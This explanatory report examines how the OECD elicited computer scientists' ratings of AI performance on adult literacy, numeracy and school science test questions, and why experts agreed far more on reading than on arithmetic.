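# When experts can reliably rate what AI can do: established and novel application domains

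## What it means to ask experts how well AI performs

Expert knowledge elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' judgements on a quantity that nobody has measured directly. Risk analysts have used it to estimate quantities such as the volume of a volcanic eruption. Since 2016 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises mostly rich countries on policy, has used it to assess artificial intelligence (AI). The OECD asks computer scientists whether the AI available at the time could do a given task. Each answer is a capability rating, meaning an expert's judgement of whether, or how well, AI at a stated date can do a stated task. The alternative is a direct measure, which is the result of running an AI system on a test.

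*Assessing AI capabilities with education tests* (Staneva, Baret and colleagues, 2023), a chapter of the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, reports that computer scientists found it easier to rate AI on an adult reading test than on a test of everyday arithmetic. The results suggest that eliciting expert ratings is "more feasible" when the task belongs to "an established application domain in AI research". In "less prominent or novel domains", experts know less about existing systems and published results, "unless they have specialised knowledge in the relevant domain". Established domains here are kinds of task with many published results and working systems, while novel domains have few or none of either.

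"Feasible" means only that experts can do the rating and have some information to base it on. Their ratings may still disagree or be wrong.

### Why ask, when AI can be tested

Computer scientists have built thousands of tests that anyone can run on an AI system, but the OECD's project began with expert opinions. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe the project's methods in another chapter of the same volume, give several reasons. Most direct measures cover narrow tasks, and nobody had combined them into measures of broader abilities that are meaningful to policy makers. They also miss some skills that matter for people, and often allow no comparison between AI and humans. For example, a ministry planning adult education wants to know whether AI reads a lease or a safety notice as well as a typical adult does, and a score on a research dataset of questions and answers is little help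 with that.

There are also tasks on which nobody has tested AI. Companies and laboratories put little effort into automating work that has no obvious commercial value, or that is too far beyond current techniques to be worth attempting. Staneva and colleagues think experts are useful in both cases because they can at least estimate how far AI is from being able to do the work.

Even a good test is less conclusive than it appears. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) observes that evaluations made before deployment often fail to predict performance in the real world. It proposes estimating a system's underlying capabilities and matching them to the demands of the job. That requires more testing, but also judgement about what the job demands, so evaluators can rarely rely on tests or experts alone. The OECD project found expert ratings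 costly and agreement hard to reach, so it later moved towards direct measures, but it kept its experts to interpret test results and cover what the tests did not.

### From a question to a number

The organiser of an elicitation first chooses the experts, usually by reputation. The OECD team found many of its candidates by asking the experts it already had. Reputation is weaker evidence of expertise than it looks. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, count superior and reproducible performance as part of expertise, and note that some research relies on peer nominations instead. Organisers can also test candidates before admitting them. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, recruit professionals to judge the answers of AI systems. They first give every candidate practice cases, some with known scores and some ambiguous, and look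 at how carefully the candidate reasons. Few people are suited to rating AI, and Baret and colleagues found them very busy, with those in industry often reluctant because of business secrecy.

The organiser also frames the question by telling the raters about the task, the imagined AI system, how general that system must be and how much development effort is allowed. Framing matters more for AI than for a volcano because the thing to be rated usually does not exist. Nobody had built a system for the OECD's tests of adult skills, so the raters had to imagine one. In the 2016 pilot they were to assume techniques already described in the literature, and a team with one year and one million US dollars to adapt them. These instructions still left room for misunderstanding, so two experts who knew the same research and agreed about AI could give different answers. For a question that requires reading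 a bar chart, one might imagine a program built to read bar charts and answer yes, while the other might imagine a program that must cope with any chart, table or map and answer no.

In the pilot, experts could answer Yes, Maybe or No, but it later emerged that some had used Maybe for real uncertainty and others for a hesitant Yes. From 2021, the OECD asked experts how confident they were that AI could carry out the task, and they could answer 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% or "don't know". An answer of 0% means the expert is certain AI cannot do the task, 25% that it probably cannot, and 50% that the expert has no idea either way. The ratings therefore measure experts' confidence, not AI's success rate. An expert who knows that AI gets a question right three times in four has no obvious way to record that. The written reasons that the OECD also collected partly make up for this.

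Most procedures then let the experts learn from one another. The case for discussion is strong for AI because nobody can follow every subfield, and only one member of the group may have heard of a system that does the task. Discussion also has well-known risks. A dominant person can sway the whole group, and groups drift towards extreme or overconfident positions. A good facilitator keeps the discussion open and makes sure everybody speaks.

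The last step is to combine the experts' answers. Baret and colleagues distinguish behavioural aggregation, in which the experts talk until they reach a common view, from mathematical aggregation, in which the organiser computes a group answer from the individual ones. Most named protocols in the field mix the two in different ways.

A one-shot survey combines expert judgements purely mathematically. Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone, and the organiser averages the answers with equal weight and uses their spread to measure disagreement. The method is cheap, but it doesn't correct misreadings of the question.

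In the Delphi method, as Rowe and Wright (2001) describe it in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, panellists answer anonymously, a facilitator controls what they learn of each other's answers, and they answer again, sometimes several times. The average of the final round is the group's judgement. Anonymity limits the influence of a dominant colleague, while the feedback lets panellists share information. The OECD mostly used a modified Delphi, with an online survey followed by a meeting. It invited the experts to change their ratings after the meeting, and none did, though several said aloud how they would now answer. The published numbers therefore reflect the experts' views before the meeting and leave out any agreement they reached there.

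Performance weighting, which Baret and colleagues list as the "classical method", assumes that some experts are better than others and that one can find out which. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) has data from 107 panels that used this method, with eleven experts on average. Each expert gives a low estimate (the 5th percentile), a median and a high estimate (the 95th percentile) for every uncertain quantity. Some of the quantities, about fourteen in an average panel, are calibration questions whose true values the organiser knows or will soon learn. If an expert's percentiles are sound, then over twenty such questions about one true value should fall below the low estimate, nine between it and the median, nine between the median and the high estimate, and one above the high estimate. The further the actual counts are from this pattern, the lower the expert's statistical accuracy, and the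 less that expert's answers count towards the result.

Cooke reports that across 49 panels, the performance-weighted combination missed the true value by 2.2 times that value on average, and the equally weighted one by 3.8 times. Averaging the experts' medians did far worse, because a few enormous misses dominate the average. Cooke is the method's best-known advocate, and none of these comparisons concerned AI capabilities. Baret and colleagues also see practical obstacles, because valid weights are hard to obtain and experts may resent being tested. For AI, though, calibration questions would be fairly easy to think of, since they could use recent test results that the organiser has seen and the experts have not.

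The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines performance weighting with discussion. Experts first answer calibration questions and the real questions alone. They then meet with a facilitator, mainly to make sure they all understand the real questions the same way, and answer those questions again individually. The organiser combines the second answers, weighting each expert by their performance on the calibration questions. Researchers have since applied the protocol to risks from AI.

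### The majority rule, worked through

The OECD's reading and arithmetic studies used a simpler rule than any of these. Suppose eleven experts rate one test question, and their answers are 0, 25, 25, 50, 75, 75, 75, 100, 100, 100 and "don't know". The analyst counts 0 and 25 as No, 50 as Maybe, and 75 and 100 as Yes. The analyst then drops the Maybe and, in this example, the "don't know", which leaves six Yes and three No. Six of nine is two thirds, so Yes has a simple majority. It also has a two-thirds majority if the rule requires "at least" rather than "more than" two thirds. The analyst marks the question as one that AI can answer. The test score is the share of questions marked this way, after excluding any on which the experts reached no majority.

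One or two different answers could have changed the result. If the undecided colleague had chosen No, the Yes share would have been six of ten, enough for a simple majority but not for two thirds. If two of the experts who answered 75 had answered 25 instead, the verdict would have been reversed, five to four.

The rule also discards how sure the experts were. Their ten numerical answers average 62.5%. If they gave these same answers to every question on a test, the majority rule would give AI a score of 100%, while a plain average would give 62.5% confidence. Staneva and colleagues preferred the majority rule for the adult tests because its result, unlike an average of confidences, can be compared with a human score. That is a fair reason, but a high score under the majority rule can come from many ratings of only moderate confidence.

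### Agreement and accuracy

Expert ratings are reliable to the extent that they agree between experts and between occasions, and valid to the extent that they match what AI systems do when tested. The two are easy to confuse because reliability takes much less work to check, requiring only the ratings.

Suppose ten researchers rate whether AI can fill in a customs form from a photograph of an invoice. All ten answer 0% because they remember the same two-year-old review article, in which every system failed. They agree perfectly, but they are all wrong if a system released last month can do the task.

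In 40 of Cooke's panels, with 698 experts and 586 quantities whose true values became known, agreement among the experts did not predict how well the panel did. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues tended to be more accurate than the others in panels that were well calibrated overall, and less accurate in badly calibrated ones. A consensus is therefore informative only if we already have some idea whether the group gets such questions right. Members of a scientific panel tend to have similar training, read the same journals and know each other, so a mistake in the literature they share reaches all of them.

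The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that agreement is a necessary condition of expertise, because people who really can read a situation should read it alike. For yes-or-no capability ratings, this follows from simple arithmetic. If a task has one right answer and a share *p* of the experts say Yes, then the share who are right is either *p* or 1 − *p*. Disagreement therefore limits how accurate the experts can be. If they split six to three, at most two thirds of those who took a side are right, and perhaps only one third. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since nine experts who give the same answer are either all right or all wrong.

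Shanteau, a psychologist of expert judgement, objected to treating disagreement as a defect. *What Does It Mean When Experts Disagree?* cites older authors who considered it a necessary part of scholarship. That seems right for open questions in a science. Einhorn's condition has more force for present AI capabilities, which Baret and colleagues say "should be knowable". As the bar chart shows, though, two raters who have imagined different systems can disagree and both be right. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* models the correlation between two judges' numerical estimates as a result of their situation, including the information available to them, which is a reason to ask where a consensus came from before trusting it.

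How much agreement to expect from experts depends on the work. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites the field trials of the current American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, in which agreement between clinicians ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the disorder, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those clinicians were judging patients, which is their daily work. With explicit written standards, people can agree fairly well even on material that is hard to judge. Goldfarb and colleagues report 0.72, on a similar scale, for two experts who judged whether AI answers about the news were neutral. That figure shows that the two experts applied the same rules in the same way, but whether those rules identify neutrality is again a question of validity.

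### Present or future, and which kind of specialist

People confuse rating what AI can do now with forecasting when it will reach some milestone. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala gathered 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found, as they had expected on theoretical grounds, that the experts contradicted one another. The poor record of such forecasts should not be held against ratings of present systems, because a forecaster has to guess at discoveries nobody has made, while a rater needs facts that already exist, though they are scattered and in technical language.

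In practice, rating what AI can do now is hard to separate from forecasting. An expert who must imagine a year of development work on current techniques is making a short forecast about an engineering project. When the field is moving fast, the answer can change within that year, so two raters can disagree simply because one pictures the start of the year and the other pictures the end.

The expert's field also matters. An AI-subfield specialist researches AI for the kind of task in question, such as mathematical reasoning. A task specialist, such as a nurse or a virologist, knows the work itself and may know little about AI. The OECD's claim mentions only "specialised knowledge in the relevant domain", which could mean either, but the context shows that Staneva and colleagues were referring to four researchers on mathematical reasoning in AI. Their study did not examine whether a mathematics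 teacher would have helped.

Domain experts and AI researchers each know a different part of what is needed to rate AI's performance. A nurse can say what a task involves when the patient is confused and the chart is incomplete, and is likely to notice when a written description leaves out the hard part. An AI researcher knows what systems have recently been able to do, at least in areas close to their own. Baret and colleagues suspect that specialists in language processing miss advances in computer vision and so rate AI too low on questions with pictures. If that is right, "AI expert" is too broad a category for choosing raters.

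### What research on expertise leads one to expect

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein were known for opposite views of experts, Kahneman for exposing their errors and Klein for documenting their skill. When they looked for where they disagreed, they found that they mostly agreed. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, gives two conditions under which experienced people judge well. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, which are signs that actually go with particular outcomes. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse meet both conditions, as do nurses who notice an infection in a newborn before a blood test detects it. People who pick stocks or predict politics decades ahead do not, however clever they are,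 because their environments don't offer valid cues to learn.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

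Shanteau's *Competence in experts* (1992) had reached similar conclusions by comparing occupations, and argued that earlier research had paid too little attention to the task compared with the person. Experience produced real skill in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters, and much less in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. The favourable tasks had predictable outcomes, good feedback and stable subject matter. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be excellent at assessing unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the norm.

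Their theory is about intuition, and a capability rating is only partly intuitive. An expert who has just read that a system scored 95% on nearly the same questions is reporting a fact. The more a task differs from anything on record, the more the expert relies on intuition and the more the theory's conditions apply. To judge such a task well, a rater would need to have watched AI systems attempt similar ones many times and to have found out promptly where the guess was wrong. That experience would also have to be recent, because a cue that was reliable for years, such as systems failing whenever the answer depends on a diagram, can stop being true within months without anyone telling the rater. Finally, the organiser would need to specify which system to judge, since even a skilled rater can't make up for a vague question.

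Experts' confidence in their ratings is poor evidence that the ratings are valid. Kahneman and Klein find that confidence reflects how consistent the available information is more than how good it is. People often don't notice when they are making judgments outside their area of skill, so a "don't know" option on a questionnaire helps only the raters who recognize that they don't know. In the OECD's analysis, Staneva and colleagues reasonably treated a high share of uncertain answers as a warning about validity, but a low share is not evidence that the ratings are valid.

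In this light, the OECD's claim looks plausible but less precise than it first appeared, because "established" covers many published results, existing systems, and tests that resemble the question asked. Published results inform anyone who keeps up with the literature, while researchers who use a system every day get feedback from seeing it fail. A test that resembles the question comes close to answering it. Baret and colleagues noticed that their experts tended to base ratings on whatever direct measures they knew of, so some apparent expert judgement in established domains is a second-hand report of test results.

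These advantages often, but not always, occur together. Software companies can sell a capable product in an area where academics publish little. Researchers can also publish hundreds of papers on problems quite unlike the one a ministry wants to know about, which was roughly the experts' complaint about the OECD's arithmetic questions. If the volume of research makes ratings good, experts should do well anywhere in a busy field, but if they need a similar test to go by, they should go wrong even in busy fields when the question moves away from what the tests cover.

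## Adult reading and everyday arithmetic, 2016 to 2022

The OECD based its claim mainly on ratings of one test, the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC). Between 2011 and 2018, about 250,000 people aged 16 to 65 took the test in 39 countries and economies. Its literacy part has 57 questions about texts that adults encounter at work or at home, such as job advertisements, emails and web pages. *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives two examples. In one, the reader uses a web page about international telephone calls to work out when to use a particular calling code. In the other, the reader looks at a list of books on genetically modified food and picks the one that criticises the arguments on both sides.

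The numeracy part has 56 questions on everyday arithmetic, such as managing a budget or making sense of statistics in the news. The numbers often appear in a picture, graph, table or map. PIAAC places questions and people on the same scale, so a person in the middle of Level 2 answers about two thirds of Level 2 questions correctly. For the AI ratings, the OECD merged the levels at either end, leaving four groups: Level 1 and below, Level 2, Level 3, and Level 4 and above.

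### Three rounds of rating

In the May 2016 pilot, eleven computer scientists from fields such as language processing, computer vision and commonsense reasoning met for two days and judged whether computers could answer each question, choosing Yes, Maybe or No. The pilot focused on techniques that researchers had demonstrated but few workplaces had adopted. Elliott (2017), in *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*, concluded that 62% of workers in OECD countries used literacy, numeracy and computer problem-solving daily at a level that computers were close to reproducing, while only 13% did so at a higher level. These findings could change a country's education policy, but they depended on the judgments of eleven people.

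The OECD repeated the exercise in December 2021 and published the results in *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023). Six of the original eleven experts took part, along with five new ones. They received the questions a week ahead, had two weeks to fill in an online survey, and discussed the results in a four-hour online meeting. This time they used the scale of confidence from 0% to 100%.

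The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* sets out the instructions given to experts. As in the pilot, they were to assume that developers could use published techniques and had one year and one million US dollars. They were also to imagine two separate systems, one for all the literacy questions and one for all the numeracy questions.

The first eleven experts disagreed so much on the numeracy questions that the OECD brought in four more, all specialists in mathematical reasoning in AI. These four rated the questions in September 2022 under revised instructions. Most of the OECD's published numeracy figures combine ratings from both groups.

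### Consensus on reading, division on arithmetic

The table gives the main figures for the 2021 and 2022 ratings, which come from the OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* and the summary of results in the same book.

| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 57 | 56 |
| Experts | 11 | 15 |
| Questions with a simple majority | 54 | 53 |
| Questions with a two-thirds majority | 48 | 18 |
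| Average size of the majority | 78% | 62% |
| "Maybe" and "don't know" answers | 20% | 12% |
| Questions AI could answer, by simple majority | 80% | 66% |

The experts reached two-thirds agreement on most of the reading questions and on about a third of the arithmetic ones. The gap widens if votes are weighted by confidence, so that an answer of 75% counts as three quarters of a Yes. With this weighting, 30 reading questions and only three arithmetic questions still had a two-thirds majority.

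An average majority of 62% on the numeracy questions is barely a consensus. Excluding uncertain answers, about thirteen of the fifteen experts voted on a typical numeracy question. If thirteen people tossed coins, the larger side would contain 61% of them on average. About nine experts voted on a typical literacy question. Their average majority was 78%, compared with the 64% that coin tosses would give.

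Many of the numeracy experts, though, answered very consistently rather than at random. They disagreed about how well AI would do on the test as a whole. Five of the fifteen gave AI an average of 20% or less across all the questions, while four gave it 80% or more. The OECD measured this spread as the standard deviation of the experts' average ratings, which is roughly how far a typical expert was from the group's mean. In numeracy it was 22.3 points in 2016, 35.1 in 2021 and 24.0 among the four specialists in 2022. In the literacy rounds and a later study of school science questions, it was between 14.5 and 17.3.

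Although the experts were divided on numeracy, they chose "Maybe" or "don't know" less often there than in literacy. The OECD reports the same pattern for the first eleven experts alone, so the four specialists' answers don't account for it. At least a fifth of those eleven were uncertain on only 18% of the numeracy questions, compared with between 39% and 54% of the questions in the other rounds. An organiser who looked only at the experts' confidence would have trusted the numeracy ratings more than the literacy ratings.

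The overall score for literacy is much more reliable than the one for numeracy. In literacy, the experts thought AI could answer all the easiest questions, 93% of those at Level 2 and about 70% of the rest. That put AI at about Level 3, and 90% of adults are at that level or below. In numeracy the figures were 67%, 75%, 63% and 40%, from the easiest group of questions to the hardest. The 40% is two questions out of five, excluding one on which the vote was tied. On many of the numeracy questions, a single expert could decide the verdict. The OECD still needed a numeracy level for AI to estimate the effect on jobs. If AI was at Level 2, 27% of workers did arithmetic daily at or below its level, compared with 44% if it was at Level 3. The OECD could not tell from the ratings which level was right.

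### One logbook, two questions

The experts' discussion of one Level 2 numeracy question helps explain the disagreement. Test-takers see a logbook in which a salesperson records the miles she travels on work trips, and must work out how much she should be reimbursed for the last one. The answer is the number of miles times the rate per mile, plus a fixed daily amount for other expenses. With invented figures, a one-day trip of 180 miles at 50 cents a mile, plus $40 for the day, comes to $130.

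One group of experts thought AI could fill in the mileage claim, because developers could train a general question-answering system further on many similar tables. The other group accepted that this might work for the logbook, but gave lower ratings because they doubted that anyone could build a single system to handle the entire numeracy test. The groups were therefore judging different things, and the logbook itself hardly affected the second group's ratings.

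Experts who read the task in the second way, as asking about one general system, are in effect answering the same question 56 times. If they think no such system is within reach, they will answer No for the logbook, the map and the bar chart. This fits the finding that numeracy majorities were about equally narrow at every level of difficulty, whereas in literacy, agreement was highest on the easiest questions. It may also explain why so few numeracy experts answered "Maybe", since they would have settled the main issue before looking at each question.

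The instructions required one system for all the numeracy questions, which favoured the low raters. According to the OECD, experts did not always follow that rule. Even those who did could disagree, as the group's discussion of how to build such a system showed. One of the optimists proposed a program that would recognise the type of each question and pass it to a specialised program trained on that type. This would count as a single system, though small changes to the questions could defeat it. An expert with middling ratings suggested combining separate components for language, images, analogies and problem solving. Some of the low raters had in mind one model that learns all the task types together, from text and images, and thought that such models were still at an early stage. The instructions did not specify whether the system also had to handle similar questions outside the test, and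 these designs differed most on that point.

The strongest evidence that the imagined system mattered comes from the experts who took part twice. The OECD gives the average numeracy rating of each of them, leaving out the answers of "Maybe":

| Expert | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
| Kenneth Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Arthur Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
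| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |

Rus explained that he rated AI lower on arithmetic in 2021 than in 2016 because he had assumed a much more general system, not because he thought AI had become worse. His literacy ratings fell for the same reason. His change of assumption held down the six experts' average, which rose from 58% to 67% but would have risen from 56% to 80% without him.

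The full panels judged that AI could answer about 80% of the numeracy questions in 2016 and 66% in 2021. AI's ability can't have declined, because every technique in the research literature of 2016 was still available in 2021, and the imaginary team had the same time and money. So we know, without running a system on the test, that at least one panel was wrong or that the two panels were rating different things. The OECD calls the result implausible. Among the six experts who took part in both years, the majority verdicts rose at every level of difficulty, for instance from 54% to 93% at Level 3.

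In literacy, the full panels' score rose from 55% to 80%, and that of the six returning experts rose from 48% to 85%, so the direction of the change did not depend on who was on the panel. Both increases fit the progress in language processing, which researchers had greatly improved from 2018 on by training large models on huge amounts of text before adapting them to specific tasks. That progress supports the direction of the change, but it doesn't prove that 80% was the right figure for 2021.

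### Too little research or too vague a question

The eleven experts gave their own explanation for why they found arithmetic harder to rate. Some compared the reading questions to tasks that commercial language software already handled. Others mentioned benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, particularly the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains similar problems. They knew of nothing as similar to the numeracy questions. Researchers on AI and mathematics had mostly worked on proving theorems and on word problems, which state a calculation in a few sentences, while companies had invested in narrow uses such as verifying software. The experts thought current systems would do worse on the numeracy questions because few people had tried to solve them with AI, not because the questions were inherently harder for it.

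The OECD bases its claim about established domains on this explanation, but it also discusses a rival one. The numeracy test was more varied than the literacy test, with more graphs, images, tables and maps, so the experts had more room to interpret differently what the system had to do. On this view, they disagreed because the question was vague, and a clearer question might have produced agreement even in a neglected field.

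The second explanation of the disagreement fits the evidence better. In discussion, both groups seemed to agree that developers could solve the test with a collection of narrow programs, and that general mathematical ability was out of reach for the technology of the time. If they agreed about the technology and still gave ratings of 0% and 100%, a lack of information was not the main reason they disagreed.

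A lack of information does not explain the changes between 2016 and 2021 either. In 2016 there was little research on such problems, and about half of the numeracy questions received three or more uncertain answers. Yet among the experts who gave a definite answer, the average majority was 74%, almost the same as in literacy. By 2021 there was more research, and only 18% of the numeracy questions received three or more uncertain answers, even though the number of raters had risen from eleven to fifteen. The average majority nevertheless fell to 62%. The new answer scale may have led some experts to choose "Maybe" less often, but in literacy, where the scale changed in the same way, the share of questions with three or more uncertain answers stayed at about 40%.

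One possible reason for this pattern, according to the OECD, is that experts agree easily when they know only a few facts about a subject, but may draw different conclusions when there is a lot of new information. If so, more research could reduce agreement at first and increase it later, and a field that has just become active would be an especially bad place to look for a consensus. This is speculative, because the panel and the wording of the task also changed between the two years, but it does count against the idea that every additional paper makes ratings more consistent.

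Vagueness caused problems in literacy too. Some experts thought a system could answer certain questions by "shallow" processing, which means finding a passage worded like the question. Others thought a system for the entire test would need to interpret the text's meaning, and they gave lower ratings. The group split evenly on several literacy questions with graphs. One shows a newspaper article with two bar charts ranking ten countries on financial measures, and asks for two countries whose values fall within a given range. Optimists argued that a year of training on similar charts would be enough. Pessimists replied that no general system could yet answer arithmetic questions while handling graphs, images and other formats, and that building one would take breakthroughs well beyond the hypothetical budget. When questions in this established domain included more than plain text, experts disagreed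 in much the same way as they did in numeracy.

The variety of the numeracy test also makes it less clear what the ratings measured. One question asks people to count packaged bottles in a picture. This is easy for most adults, and the counting would be easy for a machine, but the packaging hides many of the bottles. Experts in the pilot gave AI their lowest rating on this question because they doubted that it could recognise the bottles. In 2021 the OECD asked experts which parts of a task AI could do, to separate arithmetic from problems like this one, but few answered and the OECD later stopped asking. Difficulty with pictures may be one reason why AI's score was lower on the easiest numeracy questions than at Level 2, and why the easiest questions drew the most uncertain answers.

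The two explanations are probably connected. A well-known benchmark measures what systems can do, but it also gives researchers a shared idea of the task, including what the questions look like, what counts as an answer and how to score it. Two experts who know the Stanford dataset will tend to imagine similar systems when they read a PIAAC literacy question. The experts had no such shared example for the salesperson's logbook and had to make up their own. If this is right, previous research made the literacy ratings more consistent partly by making the question less vague, and good instructions might partly do the same in a field with little research.

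The PIAAC ratings can't show how much each factor contributed, because the established domain was also the one with the more uniform test. The science study doesn't help much either, because its questions were mostly text and both explanations would predict its fairly consistent ratings. A better comparison would use a varied test from a busy field and a uniform test from a neglected one.

### What the four specialists added

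The OECD makes an exception to its claim for experts with "specialised knowledge in the relevant domain", citing the 2022 round as evidence. It chose the four specialists for their publications and participation in conferences on mathematical reasoning in AI. They found the numeracy test easier to evaluate than the first eleven experts had, which the OECD attributes to the specialists' better understanding of the domain.

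The specialists also had better instructions. The OECD gave them a description of the skills that PIAAC is meant to measure, along with nine sample questions that varied in format and difficulty. Before rating anything, they had to describe a single system that could tackle the whole numeracy test. The hypothetical budget changed from one million dollars to that of a major commercial AI project, which the earlier experts had considered more realistic. The specialists could also assume minor changes to a question's format, so that a system would not fail merely because it couldn't click on an answer.

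We therefore can't tell whether the four found the task easier because they were specialists or because the OECD explained it better. AI had also improved at mathematical reasoning in the nine months since the first eleven gave their ratings. To separate these effects, the OECD could have asked the original eleven to rate the arithmetic again under the new instructions, or asked some specialists to use the old ones.

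The specialists' majority verdicts were close to the first group's, somewhat higher at most levels of difficulty and 12 percentage points lower at Level 2. The OECD concluded that neither the new instructions nor the change of expertise had much effect on the group result. This is possible, but the evidence is weak because the first group's result already depended on single votes, so a similar result from another group could easily be a coincidence. Several changes may also have offset each other. Requiring one system would tend to lower the ratings, while a larger budget and nine months of progress would tend to raise them.

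The specialists also disagreed with one another. One gave very low ratings and two were in the middle. The fourth's ratings are mostly positive in the OECD's first book and mostly negative in its later one. The first account seems more likely to be right, since both go on to describe experts with high ratings. The standard deviation was 24.0, lower than the 35.1 of the first eleven, but that difference means little with only four people, since replacing a single outlier could have halved it.

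All four specialists found the instructions clear, and none regarded the variety of the questions as an obstacle to evaluating a single system, so the new instructions seem to have worked in that respect. The specialists now disagreed about how to treat the year allowed for development. Researchers had recently released the MATH dataset, which became the leading benchmark for mathematical reasoning, and several language models adapted to quantitative problems, such as Google's Minerva. Large AI laboratories were also working on models that could process both images and text. Three of the specialists reasoned that AI was already so close to solving the numeracy test that a development project would succeed in less than a year, and they gave middle to high ratings. The fourth gave the lowest ratings because he based them on the techniques of September 2022, which could not yet solve the test,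 though he agreed that AI would probably solve it within a year.

The four experts had much the same view of the field and where it was heading. They differed mainly over whether to rate AI as it stood at the start of the development year or as they expected it to be at the end. The OECD had seen a similar problem before, when the first eleven experts agreed more than was apparent from their ratings, and it now proposed to shorten the development period. Another solution would be to ask separately what existing systems can do and what a year of work would add.

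The evidence for the exception is therefore weak. Specialists found the rating easier and knew about relevant recent work, which supports only the "feasible" part of the OECD's claim. Their ratings were not clearly more consistent than those of the generalists. We also do not know whether they were more accurate, because the OECD had no results from a real system on the numeracy test to compare them with. The specialists contributed most in their discussion, where they explained how close the field was and why, but the ratings reflected little of this.

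### The forecast for 2026

In the 2016 pilot, three of the experts (Davis, Forbus and Graesser) also predicted how AI would do on the same test in 2026. By majority, they predicted that AI would be able to answer 91% of the literacy questions at Level 3 and 80% of those at Level 4 and above. For numeracy, the figures were 86% and 40%. The 40% was lower than the whole panel's rating of AI in 2016. The three had given some of the lowest numeracy ratings in the pilot, so their predictions don't show what the full group would have expected.

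In 2021 all eleven experts made predictions, and the majority expected AI to be able to answer every literacy and numeracy question by 2026. The four specialists, who gave one rating for the numeracy test as a whole, came to the same conclusion. The forecasts looked unanimous even though the experts' ratings of current AI had differed sharply. That earlier dispute was largely about whether the system had to be general, and anyone who expected general systems within five years could say Yes under either reading. Several experts also said that they were used to looking three to five years ahead because research grant applications required it.

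Because the forecast follows the majority rule, 100% does not mean that the experts expected a perfect score, and a few mistakes by a system would be only weak evidence against their forecast.

The most direct check of the forecast would be to give current models the same questions and pictures that adults see, but when the OECD commissioned tests of real systems in 2023, it used questions from its school survey. The forecast therefore has to be judged on tests of similar material, which support it for text and calculation. In 2020 Hendrycks and colleagues gave AI models 57 tests in subjects from elementary to university level. The largest version of GPT-3, the model that many of the OECD's experts had in mind a year later, correctly answered 44% of the questions and did worst in subjects that involve quantitative reasoning or human values. By early 2023 GPT-3.5 had done well on college-level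 tests in subjects such as psychology and environmental science. Frieder and colleagues found that GPT-4, released in March 2023, did well on undergraduate mathematics but often failed at graduate level.

Undergraduate mathematics is much harder than anything in a mileage claim, so the calculations in the numeracy test were within AI's reach about six months after the experts said it would probably solve the test within a year. AI has since become much better at mathematics. The experts were right about the calculations, and if anything too cautious about the date. The pilot's forecast of 40% on the hardest numeracy questions now looks much too low.

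Results on written mathematics are weaker evidence of how well a model will answer questions that depend on a picture. A model can use the right method to calculate the salesperson's expenses and still misread a row of the logbook, or it can count only the bottles visible in the package. The experts in 2021 had identified graphs and images as the hard part of the test. Fully confirming their forecast would require running a current model on those questions several times each, to see whether correct answers were luck.

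## School science questions checked against a real system

For school science, unlike adult reading and arithmetic, the OECD could check some of its ratings against a real system's answers. In 2022 it asked experts to rate AI on questions from the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. A year later it tested a model on some of the same questions.

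The study used 20 science questions that the OECD had already published. The easiest ask for a simple fact, while the hardest ask students to understand how a study was designed or to use data to choose between rival views. Most are plain text, though some include images, graphics or tables.

Two groups rated the questions. The core group of twelve experts from the adult-skills studies saw the questions in advance, filled in a survey and then met online. The other group, 33 newcomers, worked alone and had a month to finish.

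### One system for the whole test

The numeracy raters had disagreed largely because they imagined different systems, so the OECD tried to make the science raters settle on one. It gave them much the same instructions it had given the four specialists in mathematical reasoning, including the imagined budget of a major commercial project. After reading a description of the test and ten example questions, each expert outlined a single AI system and rated how well it would do on each question. Baret and colleagues compare the ten examples to training data because the examples show the range of questions the system must handle.

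The science ratings were fairly consistent, but we can't attribute this to the new framing because the literacy ratings, which the OECD had collected under the old instructions, were fairly consistent too. Baret and colleagues thought experts understood the task better than before, though they still needed group discussion to clear up misunderstandings, and the 33 newcomers had no such discussion.

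### Finding 33 experts

The OECD contacted 189 people, of whom 63 expressed interest and 33 completed the survey. Established researchers were much less likely to finish than students. The team wrote to 170 researchers in 19 countries; 44 replied and 18 finished, or about 11%. The other 19 people were graduate students who had responded to a notice, and 15 of them finished, so students made up almost half of the new experts.

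Baret and colleagues also tested what persuades researchers to take part. They randomly divided the 44 who had replied into four groups of eleven, and offered one group €800, one co-authorship of a future report, one both, and one nothing. Everyone who finished received both in the end. More than half of those offered only money completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship, and the combined offer worked best. These rates imply that at least 13 of the 22 people offered money, with or without co-authorship, finished the survey, and at most five of the other 22 did.

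The respondents said their strongest motive was interest in the assessment and its questions. The random assignment is better evidence than their own account, and it suggests that money was a stronger motive.

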